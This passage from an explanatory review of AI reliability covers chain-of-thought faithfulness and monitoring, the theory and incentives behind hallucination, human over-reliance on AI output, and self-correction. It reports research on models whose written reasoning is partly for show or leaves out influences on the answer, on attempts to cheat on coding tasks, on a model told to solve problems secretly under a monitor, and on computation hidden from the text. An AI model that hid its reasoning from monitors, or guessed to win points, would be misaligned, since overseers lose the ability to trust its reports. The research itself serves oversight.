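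In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested how early the final answer could be predicted in the chains of two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. At each point, they compared a probe's prediction with that of another language model reading the text so far. On MMLU, the probe could predict the answer almost from the start, long before the other model could predict it from the text. On the harder GPQA questions, the two improved more closely together. The average gap between their rates of improvement for DeepSeek-R1 was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA. For GPT-OSS-120B it was 0.435 and 0.227, so even on hard questions a fair amount of its written reasoning was for show.

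"Performance" is a loaded word for some of this reasoning, since someone who already knows a theorem can still write out a valid proof that reaches its conclusion only in the last line. A chain of thought is more misleading when it expresses doubt after the model's answer is settled. The study's results are encouraging on this point, because backtracking and sudden realisations appeared almost only in responses where the probe also registered a large shift.

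Some decisions do form late. In models that must choose between acting and abstaining, *Why2Speak* (2026) found little trace of the decision for most of the chain. On the measure Cox and colleagues used, probes scored 0.64 to 0.68 through the first three-quarters, hardly better than a prediction from the text alone, and 0.976 at the end. The paper also warns that a probe placed after the chain may only detect what the model has already written, so agreement between the probe and the text at that stage proves little.

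Probes might eventually help catch omissions that no reader could. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) describes work by Mirtaheri and Belkin in which probes applied before the first word of the chain predicted whether a model would use a planted hint. The probes did this as well as a language model that had read the whole chain. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) goes further by turning the model's internal calculation at each token into words, to find where the chain starts to diverge from that calculation.

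### When the task requires the chain

Hint tests produce low faithfulness scores because their hints are unusually easy to use. A model can copy option B from a prompt without any working, so its chain of thought can discuss something else. METR's 2025 study therefore gave models clues that they had to work out, such as the sum 7 + 8 × 2. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* summarises METR's finding, and a similar one by Emmons and colleagues, as showing that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well.

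Much of the other evidence fits. The model Lanham tested depended most on its chains for algebra, the probes of Cox and colleagues did worst on logical deduction, and DeepSeek-R1's chains tracked its internal state most closely on graduate-level science. This helps anyone monitoring a model for dangerous behaviour, provided the behaviour takes a lot of reasoning. It helps less with detecting whether a stray remark swayed a decision, since a remark can do that without any reasoning.

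The reassurance also applies to fewer tasks as models improve, because whether a task requires a chain of thought depends on the model. Boppana and colleagues could read the answer earlier in larger models than in smaller ones on the same questions.

### GPT-6 Astra in ordinary conditions

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, suggests that this has begun to matter. OpenAI measured monitorability by testing whether a second model could work out particular facts about Astra's behaviour from its chain. In some tests OpenAI alters the task, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor has to tell whether the change affected the answer. In others it has to identify the steps Astra took or a property of the result, such as an attempt to cheat on a coding task. The score, called g-mean², combines two rates:

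g-mean² = share of real cases caught × share of innocent cases cleared

A monitor that caught 80% and cleared 90% would score 0.72.

When neither model was encouraged to hide anything, Astra's chains scored lower than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most lengths. This was mainly because Astra wrote shorter chains, some empty or nearly empty, that left out the evidence the monitor needed. Most of the gap closed when OpenAI compared longer chains of equal length.

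In two sets of tests, the gap didn't close. One set adds a patient's opinion to a health question, so it works like a planted-hint test. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its chains gave reasons that appeared independent of it. Astra's final answers, however, cited the opinion more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did. Young found the reverse pattern in open-weight models. Reading only the chain can now miss an influence that the final answer reveals.

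Some of Astra's reasoning happens outside text. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested models on competition mathematics problems without letting them write out any reasoning, and graded the problems by how long they take to solve. Astra solved half of the problems at the 30.9-minute level, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved half at the 3.6-minute level. The institute cautions that some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data, which would inflate its result.

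Astra's design also allows calculations that don't appear in the model's written reasoning. Kahn (2026), in the *Fortune* article *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future...*, reports that part of the model uses recurrent depth. An ordinary model passes each token through its layers once, while a model with recurrent depth has a block of layers that processes its own output several times before the model writes anything. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues replied that the company had limited the technique to keep Astra's reasoning legible. Several of the critics were less worried about Astra than about other companies taking the method further.

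Long stretches of reasoning still seem to need text. OpenAI gave Astra mathematics problems that normally took it between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens, and told it to solve them secretly while working on a programming task. Astra solved some of them, but a monitor that could read its chain of thought and its actions detected the mathematics every time.

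## Why do models hallucinate, and why does it persist?

Large language models rarely misspell a word or leave a bracket unclosed, but they invent birthdays and paper titles. Kalai and colleagues explain this difference with a theorem about what a model can learn from text. They argue that hallucination persists after later training because the usual way of scoring models rewards guessing.

### Producing a text and judging one

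Spelling follows patterns that recur throughout the training text, but a person's birthday doesn't follow from anything else about them. In OpenAI's comparison, a program given millions of labelled pet photographs can learn to tell cats from dogs, but no number of photographs will teach it to work out a pet's birthday.

Kalai and colleagues make this precise by comparing the task of producing a valid text with that of judging whether a given text is valid. As before, V is the set of valid texts, E is the set of plausible texts with an error, and err is the probability that the model's output is in E. They assume that the training text contains no errors, so if a model still hallucinates, bad data can't be the whole explanation.

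Their "is it valid?" problem is a test in which half the items are valid texts that follow the same distribution p as the training text. The other half are errors picked from E at random, all with the same chance. Any language model can take this test. If it gives a text a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, that counts as the label "valid". Anything else counts as "invalid". Write err_iiv for the share of labels that are wrong. Theorem 1 then holds for every model:

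err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The factor of 2 makes sense in the extreme case. A model that can't tell valid texts from errors at all mislabels half the test, and doubling that gives an error rate of 100%.

The first correction, |V|/|E|, is the number of valid texts divided by the number of possible errors, which is small when errors far outnumber valid texts. The second, δ = |p̂(T) − p(T)|, is the gap between how often the model produces texts in T and how often they occur in reality, where T is the set of texts that the model gives a probability above 1/|E|.

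Suppose a person's birthday is missing from the training data, although real texts about it always give the right date. V contains that date and "I don't know", and E contains the 364 wrong dates. A model that treats all dates alike gives each a probability of 1/365, which is just below the threshold of 1/364, so every date is labeled "invalid". This label is right for every error and wrong for every valid text, so err_iiv is one half. T is empty, so δ is 0. The theorem gives an error rate of at least 1 − 2/364, or 99.5%, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

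The proof treats texts above and below the threshold separately. The mislabelled texts above it are errors, and the model produces each with a probability of more than 1/|E|. Each makes up at most 1/(2|E|) of the test, because half of the test is divided equally among all the errors. The model therefore produces these errors at least twice as often as they appear in the test.

Below the threshold, the mislabelled texts are valid ones. Suppose they make up a share b of real text, and so b/2 of the test. The share of the model's output that falls below the threshold must be within δ of b. At most |V|/|E| of the model's output can be both valid and below the threshold, since there are at most |V| such texts and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest of the output below the threshold, at least b − δ − |V|/|E|, must be errors. Adding the two parts gives the theorem.

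The result is informative only if δ is small, and Kalai and colleagues give a reason to expect this of a base model. If the model gave the texts in T too little probability overall, multiplying all their probabilities by the same factor would improve its predictions, and training should already have made such a simple improvement.

### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and colleagues use a method from Alan Turing to estimate how often a base model will face a question like the birthday one. The share of observations that have occurred exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next one will be new.

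Suppose the training text contains 1,000 mentions of birthdays. Eighty celebrities are mentioned ten times each, and 200 other people once each. The singleton rate, sr, is 200/1,000, or 20%. About a fifth of any further mentions would therefore concern people not in the training text, and the base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

The unavoidable errors concern people the model has never read about, rather than facts it read once and forgot. A program could memorise all 280 birthdays and still have no information about anyone else's. The proof, in the supplement by Kalai and colleagues, uses the fact that an unseen birthday is independent of the training data. One can therefore imagine drawing it at random after training, and no learning method could predict the draw. The 20% also assumes that questions follow the same distribution as the training text, so a user who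 asks mostly about celebrities will see fewer errors.

The full version of the bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, has a term for the number of training examples, N:

err ≥ sr − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

With a million examples, that term is about 0.12, so a singleton rate of 20% implies an error rate of at least about 8%. With 100 million examples, that minimum rises to 18%. A program that memorises everything it has seen and guesses evenly among the dates for everyone else has a δ of 0, and with the same singleton rate and 100 million examples, its error rate is at most about 20.1%. The singleton rate is therefore close to the lowest error rate that a model with no mismatch can achieve.

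*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), by Miranda Muqing Miao and Michael Kearns, supports the relationship with controlled simulations, in which hallucination rose roughly linearly with the singleton rate. Miao and Kearns also gave extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the total. This increased the mismatch between the model and its data, and in some cases halved the hallucination rate. The theorem allows this result because a larger mismatch, δ, lowers the minimum error rate.

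### Patterns that a model represents badly

Models also make errors on questions that have a clear rule. In the 2025 preprint of the paper, OpenAI describes asking DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK. In ten trials the model answered 2 or 3, probably because it receives the word as tokens, such as D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than as letters. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 gets the count right by spelling the word out first. In the chain of thought shown in the preprint, R1 leaves out one of the Es, but this doesn't affect the number of Ds.

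The theorem covers this case too. Let opt be the lowest misclassification rate that any setting of the model's weights could achieve. More training data cannot push the error rate below about 2 × opt, however clean the data are. If a question has C options and exactly one is right, the bound becomes

err ≥ 2 × (1 − 1/C) × opt

The old two-word model gets the same two words as input whether the correct ending is "her mind" or "his mind." For this model, C is 2 and opt is one half, so it is wrong at least half the time.

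The account based on singletons doesn't easily explain invented references. Publications tend to appear in many places, such as CVs, journal pages and other papers' bibliographies, so few should be singletons. Yet fabricated references are among the best-known hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database. This is plausible and consistent with a lower bound, but they don't test it.

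The preprint lists further causes. A model can repeat falsehoods from its training text. It can get a question wrong because similar questions are rare in that text, such as whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier. It can also be asked something that no feasible computation will answer, such as what an encrypted message says.

### Why guessing pays

All of this applies to base models. Post-training could in principle teach a model to decline to answer when it doesn't know, and developers have made considerable progress on this. But when Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots in November 2025 what "PGGB" stands for, each gave a specific but wrong expansion, such as DeepSeek's "Perfect Guard Group Buy".

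Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination persists because of how benchmarks are scored. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing a birthday at random earns 1/365 of a point on average, while declining to answer earns nothing. They reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for declining. The exception, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, with 3 or 4 for a response that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 for a fair one with problems such as hallucinations. An honest "I don't know" may therefore score below a response that contains a hallucination.

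Suppose instead that a wrong answer costs L points and declining scores 0. A model that has a probability q of being right can expect this from answering:

q − L × (1 − q)

That is above zero only when q is greater than L/(1 + L). With a penalty of 3, the threshold is 75%. For a model that is 60% confident, the expected score from answering is 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6 points, so it should decline. At 80%, the expected score is 0.8 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.2 points, so it should answer. A penalty of 1 puts the threshold at 50%, and a penalty of 9 puts it at 90%.

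Giving partial credit for declining creates the same incentive to decline when unsure. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer 0 and "I don't know" 0.75, the model that is 60% confident still scores higher on average by declining.

No single penalty for errors suits every use, because a made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than a made-up weight limit for a lift. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose "open rubrics", in which the question includes the scoring rule. A model can then guess freely when errors carry no penalty and decline to answer when the penalty is high, as students do in exams. They want existing benchmarks to adopt such rules, because developers give far less attention to special tests for hallucination.

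Telling models that only correct answers earn credit can reverse o4-mini's narrow lead over GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA. In a new run with no scoring rule in the prompt, o4-mini led by 20.6% to 16.0%. With the rule added, GPT-5-mini led by 21.8% to 20.2%. GPT-5-mini had scored lower without the rule because it declined 63.2% of the questions, not because it knew less.

The argument that scoring makes hallucination persist still rests mostly on incentives. Kalai and colleagues did not compare a model trained for accuracy with one trained for a score that penalises wrong answers. OpenAI also concedes that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations. They influence which models and methods developers choose. Hallucination rates have also fallen a lot, even while accuracy has dominated the leaderboards.

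### A safeguard that lowers accuracy

Kalai and colleagues tested whether the choice of score would discourage a developer from adopting a method that works. Each of four models answered the SimpleQA questions twice, then judged whether its two answers to each question were consistent. If they were, the system returned the first answer, and if not, it declined. The table gives the results, in percent, for prompts without a scoring rule. The error rates are accuracy minus the published net score, so rounding may put them off by a point.

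| Model | Right, no check | Right, with check | Wrong, no check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 61 | 28 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 42 | 44 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 36 | 47 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 34 | 30 | 20 |

The check removed about two thirds of the errors for three of the models and a third for Claude. But it lowered every model's accuracy, because one of two inconsistent answers is sometimes right. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check.

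When the prompt included the scoring rule, the check raised all four models' scores at every penalty tested (0, 1, 3 and 9). At a penalty of 1, Gemini 3 Pro went from 0.46 to 0.55 and Grok 4 from 0.22 to 0.26. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models had negative scores without the check, so a program that declined every question would have scored higher.

Two details make the result less striking. First, at a penalty of 0, where declining to answer can't help, the researchers had the model pick the better of its two answers instead, so the gain of one or two points there comes from a different method. Second, the check also helped at a penalty of 1 when the prompt did not mention scoring, raising Grok 4's score from 0.02 to 0.21, so penalizing errors is evidently enough to make the check worthwhile.

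Stating the penalty for wrong answers also shows whether a model can adjust to the stakes. However, few users attach a penalty to their questions, and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that tests without a stated rule are closer to ordinary use. Their scoring also doesn't account for hedged answers such as "probably 1882".

### How a model settles on answering

If models guess partly because they are rewarded for it, some of them should contain signs that they lack an answer even as they give one, and researchers have found such signs.

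*Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into simpler components, to find directions in the activations that track whether the model recognises a film or an athlete. Pushing the activations along these directions made a chat model refuse questions about familiar subjects, or invent details about unfamiliar ones that it would otherwise have declined to discuss. The autoencoders were trained on the base model, so post-training apparently repurposed an existing mechanism.

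In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku handles the same decision, using a name it did not recognise, Michael Batkin. When the model continued a sentence about the sport Batkin plays, as a base model would, it wrote "pickleball", but when a user asked the question in a chat, it apologised and declined to answer. They found a group of features, or recurring patterns of activity, that promote declining and are active by default in any chat. A famous name such as Michael Jordan activates other features, which respond to known subjects and suppress the first group, so the model answers. When the researchers strengthened these known-subject features for Batkin, the model named a sport seemingly at random.

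This suggests how a hallucination can start. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one he had not written. His name was familiar enough to weaken the features that promote declining, although the model lacked the information to answer. Suppressing the known-subject features eventually made it decline. The account is incomplete because the interventions had to be much stronger than the model's normal activity, and activating the features for unknown names was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan.

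Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for the decision in ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used questions that have no definite answer, or whose supporting text does not contain it. Just before the model writes its first token, they compared two scores:

Δ = (highest score of any token that starts an answer) − (highest score of any token that starts an admission of ignorance)

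A positive Δ means that the model leans towards answering. The sign of Δ matched what the models then did in 97.6% of cases. Δ tended to be lower for unanswerable questions than for answerable ones, so the models distinguished between them to some extent. But Δ was still positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions on average, ranging from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst.

To find the parts responsible, Nguyen and colleagues put an adjustable gate on each component of a model's layers. They trained the gates to separate answerable from unanswerable questions, first while applying pressure to open every gate and then while applying pressure to close every gate. Only a few components, typically about 5%, had gates that resisted this pressure. Those that promote answering tend to be in earlier layers, while those that promote abstaining come later and are often too weak to reverse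 the lean towards an answer.

The labels for these components may be too simple. Removing the ones that supposedly promote answering made the models answer more often, flipping 31.7% of decisions from abstaining to answering and only 3.4% the other way. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that these components also carry much of the information that distinguishes answerable from unanswerable questions. Simply strengthening the abstaining components doesn't solve the problem either. Moderate strengthening reduced answers to unanswerable questions from 29.6% to 19.7%, but it raised wrongful abstentions from 32.0% to 41.5%.

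A small classifier that read the circuit's activity raised the accuracy of the decision by 12.2 points, to 81.4%, and cut wrongful abstentions to 12.7%. The models therefore contained useful information that their own choice of first token did not reflect.

The two accounts of the mechanism differ in that Claude declines by default unless a familiar name overrides this, while in the open models the tendency to answer builds up first. Both may be right, since they concern different models and different kinds of question. Neither covers every hallucination. The 2026 experiments leave out wrong answers to answerable questions, such as a false year of birth for Noether, where a model may have no internal sign that its answer is wrong.

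### Is hallucination inevitable?

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, argue that no training method can eliminate hallucination. Their proof uses Cantor's diagonalisation. They number every model at every stage of its training, and every possible question. They then define the correct answer to question 1 as something other than what model 1 outputs, the correct answer to question 2 as something other than what model 2 outputs, and so on. Every model is then wrong about at least one question. A variation on the construction makes every model wrong about infinitely many.

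The proof is sound, but it defines the correct answers so that they contradict the models' outputs. A fact such as Noether's year of birth does not depend on what any model outputs. Xu and colleagues also give natural examples, such as listing every string of n letters from a two-letter alphabet. The number of strings doubles with each extra letter, so a model with limited running time must fail once n is large enough.

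Their result also depends heavily on their definition, which counts any departure from the one correct output as a hallucination. That would include "I don't know". Later in the paper, however, they accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates. They also note that their main theorem does not apply to a model with access to outside knowledge, such as a database.

OpenAI replies that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain. The preprint describes a program that never hallucinates because it answers only with a calculator and a database of fixed questions and answers, and outputs "I don't know" to everything else.

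This is consistent with Theorem 1, as the earlier birthday example shows. Suppose the model always responds "I don't know" to a question about the missing birthday. T then contains only that response. The model always produces it and real texts about the birthday never contain it, so δ is 1. The theorem then gives an error rate of at least 1 − 2/364 − 1, which is below zero, so it allows an error rate of zero. Hallucination is unavoidable only for a model that closely imitates its training text, as base models do. OpenAI's own measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions are consistent with this, since the base model was well calibrated and reinforcement learning made it less so. However, a large δ doesn't necessarily mean that a model is overconfident, since the model that always responds "I don't know" about the birthday has the largest δ possible.

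For a yes-or-no question where "I don't know" is also a valid response, |V|/|E| is 2 and the theorem gives no useful lower bound, so multiple choice needs its own formula. The singleton result assumes that facts are random and independent, but many real facts can be partly predicted from others. The theorem also assumes clean training data, and Kalai and colleagues expect models trained on real data, which contains errors, to hallucinate more.

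The theory's definition of "error" has also changed since Kalai and Vempala published an earlier version in 2024. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the earlier version defines a fact as any statement that the source of the training documents could produce. Under that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating if it stated a truth that Wikipedia lacks. The newer theorem avoids this by letting whoever applies it decide which texts are valid.

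Others accept that hallucination is inevitable but question how much it matters. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) argues for the claim in its title. According to *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025), that result depends on enough training data of sufficient quality. This condition is in doubt for facts that appear in the data once or never.

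*Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) shows that in some fields, a program that always finishes and never errs must abstain on some questions that have an answer. One example is a formal theory rich enough for Gödel's incompleteness theorem to apply, where some statements have a proof, some have a disproof, and some have neither. Classical results in logic show that no program that always finishes can answer "yes" to every provable statement and "no" to every disprovable one, even if any response is allowed for the rest. A program could search for a proof and a disproof side by side, but for a statement with neither it would search forever, and it has no general way to tell when to stop and abstain.

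Imamura stresses that this is a worst case and does not estimate how often real models hallucinate. For everyday facts, we can measure how many right answers a model loses by abstaining. In the SimpleQA experiment, abstaining lost Gemini 3 Pro about 10 right answers per 100 questions but avoided about 19 wrong ones.

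## Why not use the raw output and leave checking to the reader?

Correcting a model's output costs time and money, and a system that abstains when unsure also loses some right answers. A developer could skip all this, add a warning that the model makes mistakes, and let readers find them. The case against doing so rests on four premises:

- Readers catch few fluent errors.
- Next-token training doesn't tell a model which statements are true, so something else has to.
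- Checking a text is often easier than writing it.
- A plausible but false chain of reasoning deprives readers of their usual way of checking an answer.

### How many errors readers catch

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people reasoning puzzles and an optional chatbot whose accuracy they secretly controlled. People working alone got about 46% of the answers right, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender*. With the chatbot, people got 71% right when it was correct and 31% when it was wrong. Futurism's *Just Giving Up* reports that in an experiment with 359 participants, people followed the chatbot's correct advice 92.7% of the time and its wrong advice 79.8% of the time.

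Readers like these are poor at filtering out wrong answers. Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. Readers who accept answers at those rates would accept about 74 of the right ones and 16 of the 20 wrong ones. About 82% of the answers they accept would then be right, compared with 80% if they accepted every answer.

The same results also support using raw output. A correct chatbot raised people's accuracy by 25 points and a wrong one lowered it by 15, so access would help on average if the chatbot was right more than 15/(25 + 15), or 37.5%, of the time. But the chatbot also made people more confident, even when it was wrong, so they had less reason to look for cases where it had misled them.

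Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked people about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose details that a model could hardly learn from text, so the advice was nearly always wrong. In the first of five experiments, access to the AI cut the share of "I don't know" responses from 36% to 6%. In another, it cut the share of correct answers from 28% to 10%, while average confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9. In effect, users picked up the model's tendency to answer rather than abstain. When the advice appeared unrequested, as AI summaries do in search engines, 1% of responses were "I don't know", compared with 35% without AI.

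Using an unreliable assistant does little to make people distrust it unless they find out when it was wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed five questions with a model that argued for an assigned answer. When participants never learned the correct answers, a model that had been wrong every time persuaded them 48% of the time, against 38% for one that had always been right. When they saw the correct answer after each conversation, the figures were 21% and 67%. The questions were deliberately hard, and the researchers told participants not to look anything up, so readers with a search engine may do better.

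Readers with professional knowledge can miss errors too. PCMedProject's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, in which 20 primary care physicians edited AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four drafts contained errors, and 13 to 15 of the physicians failed to correct each of these drafts adequately, according to epocrates, a medical reference service. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that all but one physician sent at least one reply with an error in it.

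People may miss these errors because they look for the wrong signs. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 58% of the users who had encountered hallucinations named poor content quality as the main way to recognise them. But a well-written sentence can contain a false date. *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents* (2026) recorded the brain activity of 27 people as they read. Their responses to hallucinated words differed from their responses to other words only when they recognised the error, so the recordings are no evidence that people partly notice the errors they miss.

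### Errors that reached courts and journals

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about hallucinated material, mostly fake citations. It had 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). In an early example from 2023, a Manhattan judge sanctioned two lawyers for a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. Most of the cases in the database involve people representing themselves (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

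With a few exceptions, Charlotin's database *AI Hallucination Cases* includes a decision only if the court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated content. In each of these cases, the person who filed the document missed the hallucinated content and someone else caught it later. The database does not include errors that the court also missed.

Charlotin's count fell from 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. He attributes the decline largely to better models and tools, which suggests that correcting text before it reaches readers has done more to reduce cases than readers' vigilance. Charlotin also told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered." Nobody can calculate an error rate from these figures without a count of all the filings written with AI.

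Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, audited 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 citations from 2025 were hallucinated. Preprint moderators and journals caught only a fraction of them, although a search can usually show whether a paper exists. Large consultancies also publish hallucinations. Hale (2026), in *A major KPMG report on AI*, describes a report by the firm that was full of them.

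There is less direct evidence about harm to patients. In *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, Heydari and Alavi (2026) found 21 relevant sources, only five of them empirical. One of the five tested eight AI systems on clinical pharmacy problems, and three quarters of the systems overlooked contraindications (reasons not to give a patient a drug). Such errors are dangerous, but the finding doesn't show how often such advice reaches patients.

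### Who tells the model what is true?

Suppose the training text has ten pages about Emmy Noether, nine with the correct birth year, 1882, and one with a misprint, 1884. For each token, training penalises the model by −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If p is its probability for 1882 and it gives the rest to 1884, the total penalty for the year is

−9 ln p − ln(1 − p)

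This is lowest when p = 0.9. The best next-token predictor therefore gives the misprint a 10% probability, because nothing in the training text labels it as an error.

Models do learn something about truth, so the premise is too strong if it means that they learn nothing about it. Most writers get Noether's birth year right, so frequency is a good guide to well-documented facts, and models also develop internal signals of whether they recognise a subject. But next-token training doesn't train a model to withhold an answer when those signals are weak. That requires feedback from a rater, a reference work or a test. The theorem of Kalai and colleagues implies that even this feedback has a limit, because judgements about some people's birthdays won't teach a model the birthday of someone it has never read about.

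Errors don't have to be corrected before publication, since a reader with an encyclopedia could also check the output. The choice depends partly on the total time spent checking. If 1,000 people read a report and each spends two minutes looking up the same reference, they spend about 33 hours on a check that its author could have done in two minutes. Checking beforehand saves less time for a chatbot's reply, which usually has only one reader.

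### When checking is easier than writing

A single multiplication confirms that 83 and 97 are factors of 8,051. Someone looking for those factors by trying prime numbers in order would reach 83 on the 23rd attempt. Similarly, a proof checker has to confirm that each step follows from earlier ones but doesn't have to find the steps. A programmer can run code to see whether it works, and Pan and colleagues credit the ease of doing so for the wide use of automated feedback in programming. A reader can check a quotation by searching the source for the exact words. An ordinary sum takes about as much work to check as to do, but a calculator makes the check easy and reliable.

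These checks all have gaps. Program tests cover only the situations someone thought to include, and a proof checker can't verify that the formal statement means what the mathematician intended. An exact quotation may not support the claim it accompanies. Hicks describes free tools from the Free Law Project that compare AI's legal work with real court records. They can expose an invented case, but recognising an argument that only harms the client takes legal judgement.

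Editing an AI draft can even take a doctor longer than writing the reply from scratch. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that researchers there found this by analysing 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their doctors. C4TBH's *AI-drafted patient portal messages increase physician editing time* reports that the drafts often added errors and irrelevant details and failed to ask useful follow-up questions. To notice that a question is missing, a doctor has to work out what a good reply would ask, which is much of the work of writing one.

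Suppose writing a reply takes time w, checking a draft takes time c, and a share e of drafts need rewriting from scratch. Using drafts then saves time only if

c + e × w < w

If a reply takes four minutes to write and half the drafts are unusable, the check has to take less than two minutes.

Arbitrary facts cause a different problem. Suppose a model guesses that an obscure person's birthday is 10 March, and a critic has no more information than the model. The critic gives every date a probability of 1/365, so it would rate 10 March as probably wrong, but it would rate the correct date the same way. It can only recommend abstaining or look for evidence. If the model and the critic have both learned the same myth, the critic will probably approve it. This is why Pan and colleagues value external feedback for finding errors that a model might not detect on its own.

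An automatic critic can fail even when it has the right evidence. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) tested language models as checkers on more than 42,000 examples, including records of AI agents at work. The models often failed to detect hallucinations in the agents' records or to trace their source. Replacing a human reader with an automatic critic therefore doesn't guarantee a better check.

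### When the reasons are wrong too

Readers who don't know a fact can still judge the reasons given for it, but those reasons can mislead them. If a model calculates Noether's birth year from a false age, a reader who confirms the subtraction becomes more confident in the wrong year. And if a professor's opinion decided the answer but the model's reasoning leaves it out, readers can't consider how far to trust the professor.

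In one experiment by Jones and colleagues, some participants saw only a hint, such as "The correct answer is: A", while others could discuss the question with the model. The conversations were much more persuasive. Yet across the experiments, arguing for the truth gave the model little advantage over arguing for a falsehood, except when participants were already very confident in their own answer. Flattery was the strategy most closely associated with success.

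The experiment used conversations with models instructed to persuade, so a chain of thought that someone simply reads may have less effect. Reasons can also expose an error, since some of the wrong answers were hard to defend coherently. Still, the experiment suggests that readers can't rely on a persuasive argument instead of checking the answer.

Looking up individual facts won't catch every error. Heydari and Alavi describe a study in which Kim and colleagues attributed more than 64% of medical hallucinations to faulty reasoning rather than gaps in knowledge. A reader has to examine the reasoning steps to find such errors, which is hardest when the steps look convincing.

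### What correction can destroy

Feedback can also remove useful information from a model about how likely its answers are to be right. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 60% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 60% are right. OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 technical report found that, on a subset of MMLU, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.007 for the base model and 0.074 after post-training.

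*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) reports similar results. Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues at Apple sampled many answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and used the frequency of each answer as the model's confidence in it. Base models were well calibrated on this measure. Reinforcement learning on instructions damaged their calibration, and so did writing a chain of thought before answering.

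Suppose a base model gives the answer 1882 a probability of 0.6, and is right on 60% of the questions where its answer has that probability. After post-training, it gives 1882 a probability of 0.95 but is still right on only 60% of those questions. Greedy decoding produces the same answer from both models. But a program that withholds any answer with a probability below 0.8 would block the base model's answer and let the post-trained model's through.

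This is a good reason to keep a base model's probabilities, but a weaker reason to give people its raw text. Someone reading a chatbot's reply sees the year but not the 0.6 probability attached to it. Even a perfectly calibrated model prints a specific date when it guesses an unknown birthday. The damage to calibration may also be partly reversible. Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2022 that raising the temperature largely restored the calibration of a model trained with RLHF. In that case, feedback had made the model overconfident without erasing the information behind its confidence.

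### Where feedback should help most

Feedback can improve accuracy only if it distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. If an assistant is right 80% of the time, readers who behaved like Shaw and Nave's participants would raise accuracy among accepted answers to 82%. A check that passed 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones would raise it to 97%, since 76 right answers and two wrong ones would remain out of every 100. A critic that passed right and wrong answers at the same rate would leave accuracy at 80%, however detailed its comments were.

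If this argument is right, feedback should help most when it brings new information, such as a retrieved document, or a reliable check, such as a test run. A model that only rereads its own answer should be better at finding a faulty reasoning step than a wrong birth date. Training on human ratings should help only to the extent that raters can tell true answers from false ones, and raters who accept four wrong answers out of five could easily train a model to give answers that merely sound right.

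## Can a model correct itself without outside information?

Asking a model to check its own answer requires no search engine, test suite or human reader. In 2023, several groups reported large gains from this method. Later experiments traced much of the gain to information a model wouldn't normally have. Without that information, models in these experiments often replaced right answers with wrong ones.

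### Three procedures from 2023

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, used one model, M, to draft, criticise and rewrite. For a request x, the procedure runs as follows:

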